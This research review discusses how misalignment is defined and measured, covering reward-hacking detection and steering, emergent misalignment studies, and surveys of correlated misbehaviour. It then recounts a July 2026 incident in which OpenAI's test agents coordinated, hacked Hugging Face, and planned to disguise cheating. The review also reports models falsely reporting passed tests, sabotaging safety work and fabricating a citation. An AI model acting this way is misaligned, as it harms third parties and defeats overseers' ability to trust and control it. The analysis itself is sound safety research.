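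Quan and colleagues tested a different kind of transfer by training a small language model, Qwen3.5-4B, as a detector on five of their datasets at a time and testing it on the sixth. On Countdown-Code, its AUC rose from 0.969 before training to 0.999. Every tampering example comes from that dataset, so the detector improved on a category absent from its training. However, it had little room to improve, and some of the other datasets included modified tests. On School of Reward Hacks, a set of short language and coding tasks, its AUC fell from 0.869 to 0.729.

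The detector failed most sharply when the format changed. Training on multiple-choice questions lowered its AUC on open-ended responses from 0.783 to 0.492, which is no better than guessing, although it scored 0.999 on new multiple-choice questions. All the sycophancy examples are multiple-choice, so the experiment can't show whether the drop came from the change in category or the change in format. Still, a detector can get nearly everything right on one part of the collection without learning anything that works on another.

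Tests of reward models provide evidence of finer divisions. *HARVE* (Liu, Bo and colleagues, 2026) collected 1,203 pairs of a good response and a flawed one designed to fool a reward model, and sorted the flaws into 13 patterns in five groups. All eight reward models tested had weak spots. GRM-Llama-3.2 preferred the good response in 98.6 percent of pairs for one pattern in the "sycophantic" group, but in only 21.4 percent for another pattern in that group, where the flawed response leaves out appropriate caveats.

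Liu and colleagues then selected the few patterns on which each reward model did worst, looked for the change in activations that went with each pattern, and edited the models to ignore those changes. The models improved by an average of 21.1 percentage points on the selected patterns, and most changed little on the others. This would fit with the patterns having largely separate internal traces, but the models also had less room to improve on the patterns that weren't selected.

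Other researchers have intervened on the model that does the hacking. *Mitigating Reward Hacking in Realistic Scenarios Through Representation Engineering* (Meek, Cox and colleagues, 2026) compared the activations of Qwen3.5-27B when it planned a hack and when it declined one, then pushed its activations away from the hacking pattern, a technique called steering. On programming tasks that no honest solution could pass, the unsteered model hacked 27 percent of the time. Several kinds of steering reduced this to 3 percent or less without a significant loss of ability.

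Steering with patterns taken from these coding tasks also greatly reduced hacking on 309 natural-language tasks from School of Reward Hacks. This is better evidence than a detector's score that hacking in the two domains has something in common, because changing the activations changed the behaviour. But Meek and colleagues used 91 other examples from the new domain to adjust the steering strength, and their most effective method there involved new training examples suited to that domain. Steering towards the hacking pattern also made characters in the model's short stories lie more often. The pattern may therefore concern dishonesty in general, which would explain the transfer even if reward hacking is not a distinct category. Meek and colleagues tested only one model.

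Fischl-Lanzoni, Pandey and colleagues (2026), in *Breaking Bad*, derived a signal of "task badness" without using examples of hacking. They had three models write stories about everyday tasks going well or badly, and used the difference in activations as the signal. Qwen3.6-27B then attempted programming tasks with contradictory tests. Over the ten turns before it cheated, the signal rose from 3.8 to 6.1 percent of the overall size of the activations, but it barely rose in runs without cheating. On one task, subtracting a moderate amount of the signal reduced cheating from 97 to 39 percent. The model still identified the tests as impossible, but it kept trying honest fixes for longer.

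Larger doses stopped the cheating for a worse reason: at the largest dose, Qwen never cheated, but in 13 of 20 runs it repeatedly reported that failed tests had passed.

The signal seems to cause some hacking but not to accompany all of it. In 73 percent of Qwen's runs without cheating, the signal at some point reached the level at which other runs cheated. The pattern was weaker in Gemma-4-31B, and in GPT-OSS-20B the signal did not distinguish cheating from honest failure. Fischl-Lanzoni and colleagues also used only coding and agent tasks. A model that flatters a user or pads a letter may not be failing at anything, so there is no obvious reason to expect the signal in those cases.

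*U-Space* (Braun, Loose and colleagues, 2026) reports preliminary evidence that a related method can detect reward hacking without labelled examples, using patterns built from chosen words. The paper is mainly about a model's uncertainty, and the result doesn't settle whether the categories share a trace.

The studies give much stronger evidence that particular kinds of hacking overlap than that all kinds share a single internal feature. A reward model treats sycophancy and length bias similarly, and a pattern from coding can influence behaviour in prose. No study here has tested one internal signal across all six of RH-Detect's categories.

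The six questions also distinguish the sycophancy that Beigi and colleagues produced by ordinary training on a reward model from the reward tampering in Countdown-Code.

| Question | Sycophancy | Reward tampering |
|---|---|---|
| Did a measure differ from what was wanted? | Yes. The reward model scored agreement highly even when the user was wrong. | Yes. A model could pass the altered test without solving the puzzle. |
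| Did developers train the system on that measure? | Yes. | Unknown. The examples come from OpenAI's o4-mini, whose training rewards are not public. |
| Did the system act competently? | Yes. Its helpfulness scores rose along with its sycophancy. | Yes, at editing the test. The edit is no evidence of its skill at arithmetic. |
| Did the system represent its conduct as unwanted? | Unknown. The Auditor read the reward model's activations, not the policy's. | Unknown. The label depends only on the contents of the test file. |
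| Did the system interfere with the measuring? | No. The reward model stayed the same. | Yes. It removed the check. |
| Did anyone come to harm? | No. | No. |

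## Experiments on whether misaligned behaviours occur together

If different kinds of bad behaviour have a common cause inside a language model, training the model in one kind should bring out others. Betley and colleagues found an example of this (summarised in Domingues, Akhtar and colleagues, 2026, *Not All Misalignment Is Alike*). They fine-tuned OpenAI's GPT-4o only on insecure code, and the model then gave harmful answers to questions unrelated to programming. It told users to electrocute themselves, suggested violence as a way to make quick money and advocated wiping out humanity. This was the first demonstration of emergent misalignment.

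Emergent misalignment differs from a jailbreak, where a user tricks a model into complying with a request it would normally refuse. According to *Activation Steering Induces Emergent Misalignment* (2026), a model with emergent misalignment can still refuse directly harmful requests while its answers to broader, open-ended questions get worse.

Two later experiments started from reward hacking. In *School of Reward Hacks* (2025), Taylor and colleagues trained models on examples of hacking harmless tasks, and the models then misbehaved in other ways. MacDiarmid and colleagues (2025) studied the kind of reinforcement learning that developers use for their products. According to *Reinforcement Learning Towards Broadly and Persistently Beneficial Models* (Jagadeesh, Arora and colleagues, 2026), the models in that experiment first learned facts about reward hacks, then trained in environments they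 could hack, and reliably learned to exploit the reward. At about the same point in training, they also began to misbehave in other ways, including attempts to sabotage safety work. The timing suggests a link, but many things change in a model during reinforcement learning, so timing alone can't show that one behaviour caused the other.

Jagadeesh and colleagues at OpenAI measured how far such an effect can spread by fine-tuning a model to give inaccurate or unsafe medical advice. The model's scores fell about as much outside medicine as within it. On scales where 1 is the best score, they fell by 0.35 and 0.30 on two health tests, 0.36 on a test of general misalignment, 0.46 on questions about alignment, and 0.27 on compliance with the rules OpenAI sets for its models.

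### The persona explanation and its rivals

One proposal is that narrow training strengthens a "persona" already represented inside the model. A language model learns from text by many kinds of people, so it learns to imitate many kinds of character. Later training selects one, a helpful assistant. If the model then trains on bad medical advice, it can fit those examples by becoming more like a malicious or careless character, which also gives bad answers about other subjects. Marks and colleagues call the general version of this idea the persona selection model. The idea requires only that some internal pattern influence many answers at once, not that the model have a character of its own.

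Jagadeesh and colleagues report that Miles Wang and colleagues (2025) found activation patterns corresponding to toxic personas. Pushing a model's activations towards these patterns reliably increased misbehaviour on a wide range of tasks. Dupré la Tour found that training on bad advice had suppressed features connected with explaining and giving advice. Reactivating these features brought the model's behaviour back towards normal.

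A rival account attributes the spread of misbehaviour to the intent or context that the training data implies. Insecure code suggests ill will when the user didn't ask for it, but not when a security teacher requested it, so training on the requested code should do less damage. MacDiarmid and colleagues' work gives this account some support. They reduced the spread of misbehaviour with a method modelled on inoculation prompting, in which the training prompts tell the model to misbehave. The model could then learn to hack when told to without learning to misbehave in general.

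Other researchers look for the cause in the training process. Soligo and colleagues (2026) argue that models learn broad misalignment more easily than narrow misalignment. To avoid broad misalignment, they added a penalty for departing from the original model's behaviour. Zhang, Weckauff and colleagues (2026), in *What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?*, tried different learning schedules on one narrow task. None clearly produced a model that learned the task equally well and stayed better aligned elsewhere, as one would expect if broad misalignment is easier to learn. They also found that a model's activations on the test questions before fine-tuning helped predict how aligned its answers would be afterwards, so how misalignment varies across questions depends partly on the original model.

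These accounts may be compatible. Training could strengthen a persona, the implied intent could determine which one, and the training process could explain why the change isn't confined to one subject. Domingues and colleagues argue that researchers have supported each account with different data, models and training methods, so nobody can yet test the accounts against one another.

### Eight behaviours instead of one rate

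Most studies measure emergent misalignment with a single rate. A model answers a small set of open-ended questions, eight in the original version, and a second model scores each answer for alignment and coherence. The rate is the share of coherent answers that score below a threshold for alignment. Domingues and colleagues built the EMERGE benchmark to find what that rate misses. It scores eight behaviours separately: abusive content, hostility to humans, help with chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons, other dangerous content, deception, discrimination, hallucination (stating false things as fact) and sycophancy.

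EMERGE counts a change as emergent misalignment only if fine-tuning caused it, it appears on questions and content outside the training subject, and it isn't merely a loss of ability. A model trained to give bad medical advice doesn't qualify just by giving more of it, so the benchmark removes test questions on the training subject. For twelve of the thirteen training datasets, Domingues and colleagues also trained a control model on the same prompts with good answers.

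They measured each change as a share of the room left for the behaviour to get worse. If r is the rate of a behaviour before fine-tuning and r′ the rate after, the shift is

Δ = (r′ − r) / (1 − r).

A shift of 0 means no change, and a shift of 1 means that the model misbehaves every time after fine-tuning. This scaling matters most for deception, which was already common. For example, Gemma-4-31B deceived in about 70 percent of the relevant answers before fine-tuning. Its rate rose by an average of 12 percentage points, about two-fifths of the remaining 30 points.

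Domingues and colleagues fine-tuned eight models on each of the thirteen datasets. The table gives the average shifts for six of the models.

| Model | All eight behaviours | Deception | Sycophancy | CBRN |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| Ministral-3-14B | 0.565 | 0.641 | 0.438 | 0.176 |
| Llama-3.3-70B | 0.306 | 0.446 | 0.127 | 0.080 |
| Qwen3-8B | 0.236 | 0.408 | 0.223 | 0.036 |
| Gemma-3-4B | 0.217 | 0.583 | 0.005 | 0.024 |
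| Gemma-4-31B | 0.079 | 0.425 | 0.011 | 0.000 |
| Qwen3.8-27B | 0.001 | 0.005 | 0.000 | 0.000 |

Qwen3-8B and Gemma-3-4B had nearly the same overall shift, but only Qwen3-8B became noticeably more sycophantic. The models trained on bad answers had an average shift of 0.233, compared with −0.023 for the control models, so fine-tuning alone doesn't explain the shift. Loss of ability might explain part of Ministral's high score, because it lost almost seven percentage points on capability tests.

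Fine-tuned models with the same overall rate of misaligned answers can also differ in specific behaviours. Domingues and colleagues compared 1,317 pairs of models with identical rates on the original eight questions, and in 68 percent of the pairs the shift in at least one behaviour differed by more than 0.20. Fine-tuning the eight models on insecure code, the dataset that started this research, gave an average rate of zero on those questions but shifted discrimination by 0.18. A low rate on a few questions is therefore weak evidence that fine-tuning did no harm.

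### One large component, and what it leaves out

Domingues and colleagues then asked how strongly the eight behaviours are correlated. They used principal component analysis, which finds the main directions in which a set of scores varies. Suppose we plot each model as a point, using its scores for deception and sycophancy. If models that are more deceptive are also more sycophantic, the points form a long, thin cloud. The first principal component is the line along the length of the cloud, and its share of the variance is the fraction of the total spread along that line. If the two scores have equal spread, this share is 50 percent when they are unrelated and (1 + 0.6)/2, or 80 percent, when their correlation is 0.6. For eight unrelated scores with equal spread, it is about an eighth.

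In EMERGE, the first component explains 77.5 percent of the variance in the shifts, and all eight behaviours contribute to it in the same direction. Deception dominates the second component, which explains 9.8 percent, and CBRN dominates the third, which explains 4.1 percent.

One can turn these shares into an effective number of dimensions. If p₁, p₂ and so on are the shares as fractions, that number is

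1 / (p₁² + p₂² + p₃² + …).

The result is 1.63, on a scale where 1 means a single component explains everything and 8 means eight components have equal shares. When Domingues and colleagues shuffled the behaviour labels, they got 7.38, so the behaviours don't vary independently.

One component explains so much, even though models with the same rate behave differently, partly because Domingues and colleagues subtracted each dataset's average profile before the analysis. If one dataset mainly increases deception and another mainly increases discrimination, the subtraction removes that difference before the components are calculated. The remaining variation is mostly in how the models respond to the same data.

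Models can differ in this way for reasons that have little to do with a shared tendency to misbehave. Ministral changed a lot on most behaviours and Qwen3.8-27B changed little on all of them, and that contrast alone can produce a large first component. Domingues and colleagues suggest that Qwen3.8-27B changed so little because of its architecture. Their fine-tuning method adjusts small parts added to a network, and it left much of this one untouched. If the architecture is the reason, part of the component measures how strongly fine-tuning affects a model. They also trained each combination of model and dataset only once, so we don't know how much the profiles would vary between training runs.

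### Two surveys of released models

Fine-tuning experiments deliberately make models behave worse. Another approach is to test models as developers released them and see whether those that misbehave in one way also misbehave in others.

In *Pressure Reveals Character*, Petrova and Burden (2026) tested 24 models from nine developers on 904 scenarios they had written or generated. The scenarios cover 37 behaviours, and many apply increasing pressure over several turns. In one, a user asks for help polishing the finances of a business that loses 90 dollars on every customer. When the model points out the loss, the user cites experience at a start-up accelerator. The model does well if it keeps to its assessment. Claude Opus 4.5 scored each conversation from 1 to 5.

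The average correlation between behaviours was 0.540, and the first component explained 60.2 percent of the variance. Petrova and Burden compare this component to the general factor in intelligence tests, where people who do well on one kind of problem tend to do well on others. A model's score for strategic deception correlated almost perfectly with the component, at 0.963.

Self-preservation was the only one of the 37 behaviours with a negative correlation (−0.113). Petrova and Burden conclude that models which score well in general show less self-preserving behaviour, but their scoring rules imply the reverse. In one scenario, a user asks whether the model would like its kill switch removed, and a score of 5 means the model clearly supports keeping it. The negative correlation therefore means that models with good scores elsewhere did slightly worse at accepting human control. With only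 24 models, a correlation this small could easily be chance, so the safest reading is that self-preservation had little to do with the other behaviours.

Jagadeesh and colleagues ran a similar analysis on 13 OpenAI models and 33 evaluations, with much weaker results.

| | Petrova and Burden | Jagadeesh and colleagues |
|---|---:|---:|
| Models | 24, from nine developers | 13, all from OpenAI |
| Behaviours or evaluations | 37 | 33 |
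| Average correlation | 0.540 | 0.107 |
| Share of the first component | 60.2% | 28.2% |
| Share that random scores seldom exceed | 14.4% | 20.8% |

The second average uses rank correlations, which depend only on the order of the models on each evaluation. The last row gives a chance baseline, because a first component explains some variance even in random data, and explains more when there are fewer models. The OpenAI result is only slightly above that baseline. Even tests with the same purpose were sometimes not strongly correlated. Among the OpenAI models, this was true of EvilGenie and School of Reward Hacks, which both test reward hacking.

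To test whether the common pattern was predictive, Jagadeesh and colleagues left out one evaluation at a time, found the first component of the others, and used it to predict how the models would rank on the one left out. The average correlation between the predicted and actual ranks was 0.288, which is better than chance but too weak for the prediction to replace a test of the behaviour itself.

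### Why the two surveys differ

The surveys differ in several ways at once, so no single comparison explains the gap.

The range of models probably matters a great deal, because correlations shrink when the members of a sample are similar. Height and success at basketball are correlated in the general population, but much less so among professionals, who are nearly all tall. Petrova and Burden's models had average scores from 2.92 to 4.66, with Mistral's at the bottom and Anthropic's at the top. GPT-5 Mini and GPT-5.2, versions of which were also in the OpenAI survey, scored 4.28 and 4.53.

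A simple calculation gives an idea of the size of this effect. Suppose each score is the sum of a part common to all behaviours, with variance V, and a part specific to one behaviour, with variance S. The correlation between two behaviours is then V/(V + S). For it to fall from 0.54 to 0.107 while S stays the same, V has to fall to about a tenth of its original value, so the standard deviation of the common part across models falls to about a third. That is plausible for models from one company, although the OpenAI sample included older and much smaller models.

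The tests in the first survey also had more in common with each other than the OpenAI evaluations did. Petrova and Burden drew their scenarios from two automated tools and their own writing, and one model judged them all on one scale. If a certain tone raises the judge's scores, models with that tone will score higher on all 37 behaviours. Petrova and Burden found that the judge's scores correlated with human ratings at 0.84 and that it showed almost no bias towards other Claude models. However, people and the judge rarely agreed about which specific faults a response had. A judge that scores by general impression would make the behaviours look more closely related than they are. The OpenAI evaluations came from many researchers and used different formats and graders, which should reduce this problem but may also add noise that hides real connections.

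Some of the 37 behaviours also overlap. The list has separate entries for "privacy" and "privacy protection", and for "deception" and "strategic deception", and each such pair raises the average correlation. Sandbagging, which means deliberately underperforming on a test, was weakly connected with the first component, but nearly all the models did well on it, which left little variation for anything to correlate with.

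Both surveys tested fewer models than behaviours. Petrova and Burden acknowledge that they could not run the standard checks of sample adequacy, and that the pattern might change with other models. OpenAI's sample is even smaller, and its 13 models are related to one another, so they provide less information than 13 unrelated models would.

More capable models may do better simply because they understand what a situation requires. In Petrova and Burden's survey, the general factor correlated at 0.72 with a broad index of capability across the 19 models that had an index score, so capability could account for about half of the factor's variance. If capability affects each behaviour only through the general factor, removing it would lower the average correlation from 0.54 to roughly 0.35. When Jagadeesh and colleagues removed capability from their scores, the average correlation fell from 0.107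 to 0.063. Capability therefore explains part of both results but not the gap between them.

Finally, developers train many behaviours at once. A company that spends more on safety will do more to train its models to be honest, protect privacy and resist manipulation. These behaviours would then be correlated across companies even if training one had no effect on the others. Petrova and Burden acknowledge this possibility, which would also help explain why correlations are weaker within one company, where differences in safety spending are presumably smaller.

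A better comparison would run both sets of tests on the same models. If the large common factor appeared only with Petrova and Burden's scenarios, the tests would be the likely cause. If it appeared with both sets, but only when the models came from different companies, the likely cause would be the choice of models.

### Rewarding good conduct in one subject

An experiment can rule out some explanations that a survey can't. Jagadeesh and colleagues varied only a small part of their models' training. The researchers generated conversations on twelve subjects, each designed to call for one of fifteen beneficial traits, such as truthfulness, openness to correction and caution about irreversible harm, and wrote criteria for a good response to each conversation. One model's reinforcement learning used 5 percent these conversations and 95 percent OpenAI's standard mixture. A baseline model trained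 only on the standard mixture, with the same amount of computation. The first model did better on 44 of 53 other evaluations, with an average gain of 9.1 percentage points.

In a narrower version, the 5 percent consisted only of conversations about health. The resulting model outperformed the baseline on 17 of 19 evaluations unrelated to health. Fourteen improvements and one decline were statistically significant. The model's score for avoiding reward hacking on coding tasks with no honest solution rose from 0.136 to 0.400. Its score for avoiding deception in its written reasoning rose from 0.595 to 0.663. A smaller gain on the test of general misalignment, from 0.840 to 0.877, could have been due to chance.

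This experiment is stronger evidence for a common cause than a correlation between released models. Released models differ in age, size, data and developer, and any of these could make good behaviours occur together. Here, the researchers changed one part of the training and kept the rest the same, so the difference in results must come from that change or from chance variation between training runs. A company's general spending on safety can't explain the difference, because both models came from the same company and had the same standard training.

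As another control, Jagadeesh and colleagues trained a model on the conversations from all twelve subjects but rewarded it for general helpfulness and following instructions. It did not improve significantly on any of ten representative evaluations, whereas it improved significantly on seven when they rewarded the beneficial traits. The gains therefore came from the kind of conduct they rewarded, rather than from the conversations alone.

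Some of the improvement came from refusing to answer. The model trained on all twelve subjects refused 23.9 percent of requests in the alignment evaluations, compared with 13.2 percent for the baseline. When Jagadeesh and colleagues compared only cases where neither model refused, the trained model still did better on 19 of 20 evaluations. But seven of those tested traits it had been trained on, and some of the other gains nearly disappeared. Its score for deception in written reasoning was 0.003 lower than the baseline's, and its score on an anti-scheming test was only 0.002 higher. The improvement on impossible coding tasks remained large, at 0.218.

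The same model also became more capable, gaining 4.7 percentage points on a set of graduate-level science questions and 7.1 points on a test of software engineering. Jagadeesh and colleagues mention these gains to show that the training did not reduce capability. Greater capability may also have caused some of the improvement in conduct, for instance by making honest solutions easier to find.

The health experiment confined training to one subject but still rewarded beneficial conduct in general. If a model learns to be truthful about medicine and then becomes more truthful about code, the same behaviour has spread to a new subject, which is weaker evidence that different behaviours occur together. Jagadeesh and colleagues recognise that their training and tests may share features such as honesty, and treat this as part of their hypothesis. A more direct test would reward a single trait,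 such as truthfulness, and check whether the model also became more willing to accept correction.

Beneficial training also seems to make emergent misalignment less likely. Fine-tuning on bad medical advice lowered the scores of the model trained on beneficial traits by 0.31 and 0.21 on the health tests, but by only 0.08 on the general misalignment test. The untreated model's score on the general test fell by 0.36. However, the untreated model had not yet had any reinforcement learning, so any kind of lengthy reinforcement learning might provide the same protection.

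### From a common cause to a definition

These results give some support to the idea that misaligned behaviours in language models form a property cluster. Narrow training can make many behaviours worse, and training in good conduct can make many better. A persona represented inside the model could explain why these behaviours occur together. If the cluster is real, a developer who catches a model cheating on its tests has reason to check whether it also deceives its users.

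The evidence that misaligned behaviours occur together is uneven. In EMERGE, deception and CBRN vary partly independently of the other behaviours. In Petrova and Burden's survey, self-preservation barely fits the general factor, and two tests of reward hacking give conflicting results for OpenAI's models. A property cluster can have such exceptions. But if the strength of the connections depends as much on the choice of models and tests as it appears to in these surveys, we should be careful about predicting one behaviour from another.

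Even a well-established common cause would not define misalignment, because the same cause can have effects that nobody would call misaligned. In EMERGE, fine-tuning on bad answers also made every model less coherent on average, but a rambling answer isn't misaligned just because the same training produced it. Misaligned behaviours can also have different causes. The CoinRun agent pursued the wrong goal, but there is no reason to think that a small network trained on one game contains a toxic persona, and nothing similar explains the boat's behaviour either.

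Before researchers could measure whether misaligned behaviours occur together, they had to decide which behaviours to count. Domingues and colleagues chose eight and say that others could be added, while Petrova and Burden chose 37 from incident records, their experience of testing and the research literature. Finding that one of the chosen behaviours has little connection with the others, as with self-preservation, doesn't make resisting shutdown acceptable. Nor would a correlation with deception make a harmless habit, such as giving long answers, misaligned. People make those judgements by asking what they want from a system.

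The six answers for emergent misalignment depend on whether the narrow training used fixed examples, such as insecure code, or a reward that the model could hack.

| Question | Emergent misalignment |
|---|---|
| Did a measure differ from what was wanted? | Not with insecure code, where the researchers chose bad examples on purpose and the model learned from them. In MacDiarmid and colleagues' experiment, yes, because the models could earn reward by hacking. |
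| Did developers train the system on that measure? | They trained it on the narrow behaviour. They did not train it on the broader misbehaviour that followed. |
| Did the system act competently? | Usually. The standard tests count only coherent answers, but fine-tuning often made models less coherent. |
| Did the system represent its conduct as unwanted? | Unknown. Some models contain patterns corresponding to toxic personas, but this doesn't show that they represented a particular answer as unwanted. |
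| Did the system interfere with the measuring? | Not with insecure code. The models that learned to hack their reward also tried to sabotage safety work. |
| Did anyone come to harm? | No. The harmful answers came up in researchers' tests. |

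## The July 2026 attack on Hugging Face by OpenAI agents

In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was evaluating broke into the production systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. Each agent was a running copy of a language model that could use tools and work for days without a person directing it.

OpenAI was running ExploitGym, a benchmark that tests whether a model can turn a software vulnerability into a working attack. The model proves success by retrieving a "flag", a piece of data that the target system protects. According to OpenAI's technical report of August 2026, the company switched off some safeguards to measure the models' full abilities and relied on an isolated environment to contain them. *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026) found that about 95 percent of the agents involved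 ran on an internal research model that OpenAI did not intend to release, and the rest ran on GPT-5.6 Sol. Wijk and Cotra work at METR and Greenblatt at Redwood Research, both AI safety organisations.

OpenAI launched tens of thousands of agents and meant each to work alone. Many had an impossible task, because the vulnerability named in their instructions could not yield the flag. In OpenAI's internal tests, 198 of the 898 tasks had never been solved by any model. Agents with impossible tasks looked for other ways to pass and discovered that they could leave one another messages. About 1,200 agents exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files on the main message board in five days. OpenAI found that 93 percent of the tasks they discussed were among the 198 unsolved ones.

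About 700 of these agents joined the attack. Between July 11 and July 13, they ran code on Hugging Face's production servers, obtained credentials and downloaded four private code repositories. Hugging Face disclosed the intrusion on July 16, and OpenAI linked it to its agents on July 20.

### What the agents were after

Within hours of setting up the message board, the agents had worked out how to compute the flag for any task, so they didn't need Hugging Face to find flags. But they had read the paper describing ExploitGym, and they believed that a scorer would read the record of each run and fail any agent that had not used the intended vulnerability, so they wanted to make a cheat look legitimate. They hoped Hugging Face had records of other ExploitGym runs, which might show how the scorer worked. Wijk and colleagues concluded that the attack seemed "primarily motivated by understanding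 the implementation of the scorer" rather than by stealing answers.

OpenAI had never implemented that check. An agent could have earned a perfect score by submitting its computed flag.

OpenAI gives a different motive, saying that the agents "looked to cheat by finding the solutions online". Some agents did ask for solutions, so both accounts may be partly right. But many agents were already confident that their task was impossible, so they would have had little reason to look for a solution to steal. This favours the account by Wijk and colleagues, although their evidence has limits. They had six days at OpenAI and about 1,300 very long transcripts, so they delegated most of the reading to GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the two models under investigation. They found that the model often adopted the perspective of the agent whose transcript it was reading. OpenAI could also redact non-public information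 from their report.

The transcripts included the agents' written reasoning. According to Wijk and colleagues, agents "realized this activity was out of scope and unethical" but joined because they thought the research into cheating would be useful and were generally inclined to help their peers. Großmann (2026), in *AI Alignment Is Neither Solvable nor Sufficient*, quotes one agent's remark that an "external infrastructure exploit is outside intended scope". The agent then reasoned that it should continue because its task was impossible and its peers were already doing the same. At least one agent refused to take part after concluding the activity was malicious.

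### Intent and knowledge

In *Clarifying "AI Alignment"* (2018), the alignment researcher Paul Christiano proposed defining alignment by intent. An AI system A is aligned with an operator H if "A is trying to do what H wants it to do". Under this definition, an assistant that misunderstands a request but is doing its best to help is still aligned, even though it is mistaken.

By this definition, the agents were misaligned. OpenAI wanted to know whether they could exploit a particular vulnerability, and told them that other approaches would fail. The agents discussed this restriction at length and worked hard to get around it. OpenAI concluded, in words close to Christiano's, that they "were not trying to do the task as OpenAI had intended".

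OpenAI would have learned nothing about the ability it was measuring from a flag obtained by cheating, even though it had asked for flags and the agents kept looking for ways to supply them throughout. The agents also planned to disguise the cheating, which makes little sense unless they expected the evaluator to reject it.

It is harder to say whose wishes the agents were trying to satisfy once they began taking assignments from one another. Wijk and colleagues found that 9 of 30 randomly sampled runs had received work that originated with a single coordinating agent. OpenAI had trained its models to collaborate in some settings, and an agent might have taken a request on the board for a legitimate instruction. If it believed that OpenAI had authorised the request, it was aligned in Christiano's sense. The remarks about scope suggest that many agents did not believe this.

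Google DeepMind's *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025) adds a condition about knowledge. It divides the risks of advanced AI into four kinds:

- In misuse, a person intentionally uses the system to cause harm.
- In misalignment, the system "knowingly causes harm against the intent of the developer".
- In a mistake, the system causes harm without knowing that its actions will have harmful consequences the developer didn't intend.
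- Structural risks come from interactions among many people, organisations or systems, where changing any one of them would not have prevented the harm.

Nobody told the agents to attack Hugging Face, so this was not misuse. Whether it was misalignment or a mistake depends on whether the agents acted "knowingly", and the public evidence on that point changed within a month. In late July, Fortune (2026) reported that the models "may not have even considered the work 'cheating'". A Hugging Face employee who had helped write the company's technical account said that the agent "wasn't trying to break things". On that evidence, it was reasonable to call the attack a mistake. The transcripts that Wijk and colleagues described in August point to misalignment. Outsiders needed the agents' reasoning, which OpenAI held, to settle the question.

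The attack is better described as misalignment than as a structural risk. Nearly all the attackers were copies of one model, and training that model differently could have prevented much of the harm. There is still some case for calling the attack structural, because OpenAI blames a combination of impossible tasks, persistent models and messages between agents, and some agents gave their peers' behaviour as a reason to join.

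Written reasoning is imperfect evidence of what a system knows, because it may not reflect what caused the behaviour. But when an agent writes that an action is out of scope and then takes it, that is much better evidence of knowledge than the boat or the traffic controller could provide.

### The working definitions of OpenAI and METR

OpenAI has described misalignment in several ways. *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) calls the agents' actions "misaligned with the goals of their assigned tasks". *Our framework for reporting model misalignment* (September 2026) introduces six further cases as "unexpected or concerning model behavior". METR puts more weight on what the system intends. According to The Decoder, METR's *Frontier Risk Report* (May 2026) documented 44 incidents in which agents "deliberately acted against their users' intentions".

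All three descriptions cover the attack. It departed from the tasks' goal of measuring a particular skill, it was concerning, and agents carried it out after noting that it was outside the intended scope. METR's "deliberately" is close to Google DeepMind's "knowingly", but METR's description doesn't require harm. An agent that fabricates a result on purpose qualifies even if someone catches the fabrication before anyone relies on it.

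"Unexpected" is a weaker test, because it depends partly on what the developer has seen before. An OpenAI team had noticed agents using an improvised message board in May, so a second message board in July was less surprising, but the agents using it were no better aligned. The definition therefore depends mostly on the word "concerning", which leaves a lot to judgement. The Indian Express' *OpenAI discloses new AI misalignment incidents* describes one of the six cases, from October 2025. A model being tested on citing public data could not find what it needed, so it uploaded a file to a hosting service and later tried to cite that file as its source. This was far less harmful than the attack on Hugging Face, but the model was also trying to pass a test by deception.

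OpenAI's documentation page *Misalignment monitoring* describes a narrower check, of "whether an agent is properly interpreting the user's instructions". Taken literally, this check would miss the attack, because the agents interpreted the restriction on method correctly and then set out to evade it. In practice, the monitor would have had a good chance of catching them, since it reviews both reasoning and actions. OpenAI also warns that a flag doesn't establish that an agent disobeyed. The monitor picks out conduct for people to review, so it can use a rougher test than an investigator would.

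### Judging by the harm

Großmann describes a broader usage in which behaviour counts as misaligned "because it produces harmful individual or societal outcomes". The attack fits this definition, since Hugging Face lost control of credentials and private code. But under this definition, whether behaviour counts as misaligned depends on how well other people's defences work. If the isolated environment had contained the agents, they could have made the same attempts without harming anyone outside OpenAI.

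Agents had done something similar in an earlier ExploitGym run. OpenAI reports that, from June 26, they gained administrator access to an internal software service. After an alert the next day, on-call staff advised that there was no need to stop the run. The service failed on July 4, which caused OpenAI some disruption but little harm compared with the later July attack. Someone judging by harm would call the first incident minor and the second serious, even though the agents in both were breaking through controls to pass a test.

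Disclosure rules can have the same gap. In September, CNA's *OpenAI to regularly disclose AI misbehavior, warns safety challenges remain* described Reuters' finding that OpenAI's agents had hijacked a dormant German wiki in the spring. OpenAI said it had not disclosed the hijacking partly because it was not a security incident. The Next Web's *OpenAI confirms the wiki incident and promises a disclosure framework within weeks* points out that the European Union's code of practice, which OpenAI signed, sets reporting deadlines for security breaches and serious harm, and that the wiki case does not fit cleanly into either category.

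One fix is to count near misses too, as *Designing Incident Reporting Systems for Harms from General-Purpose AI* does, which would include some of the earlier conduct. But judging how close an agent came to causing harm requires looking at what it was doing and what stopped it, so the classification would no longer depend on the outcome alone.

### Was it also reward hacking?

OpenAI defines reward hacking as a model finding "an unintended way to achieve an outcome that earns reward" without doing the task as intended. Under this definition, the agents' attempts to fool the scorer were at least attempted reward hacking. They were also task gaming, because the agents were cheating on a task stated in their instructions.

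The break-in fits the term "reward hacking" less well, because it earned no points itself. The agents broke in mainly to learn how to get points some other way. A student who breaks into an examiner's office to read the marking scheme is cheating, but calling this cheating leaves out most of what is wrong with the burglary. Similarly, "reward hacking" describes the purpose of the attack but leaves out what the agents did to Hugging Face.

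The attack also had a different cause from the boat's circling. A better score would have removed the boat's reason to circle. OpenAI's scorer was flawed too, because it would have accepted a computed flag, but the agents did not know this. They attacked Hugging Face because they imagined a stricter scorer that checked for what OpenAI wanted. If they had known how lax the real scorer was, they would have had much less reason to attack anyone. Fixing the scorer would therefore not have prevented the attack, but removing the impossible tasks might have.

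Some agents also risked their own scores to help the others. A few ran experiments on the scorer whose results could arrive only after they had submitted their work and shut down. Wijk and colleagues found that coordinators looked for agents that had little computing budget left and recruited them, sometimes under considerable pressure, to run risky experiments. Many agents that had seen a computed flag thought the scorer would disqualify them anyway, so they may have thought they had little to lose. Even so, the pursuit of individual reward would not explain what they did, because they were trying to help a whole group of agents pass.

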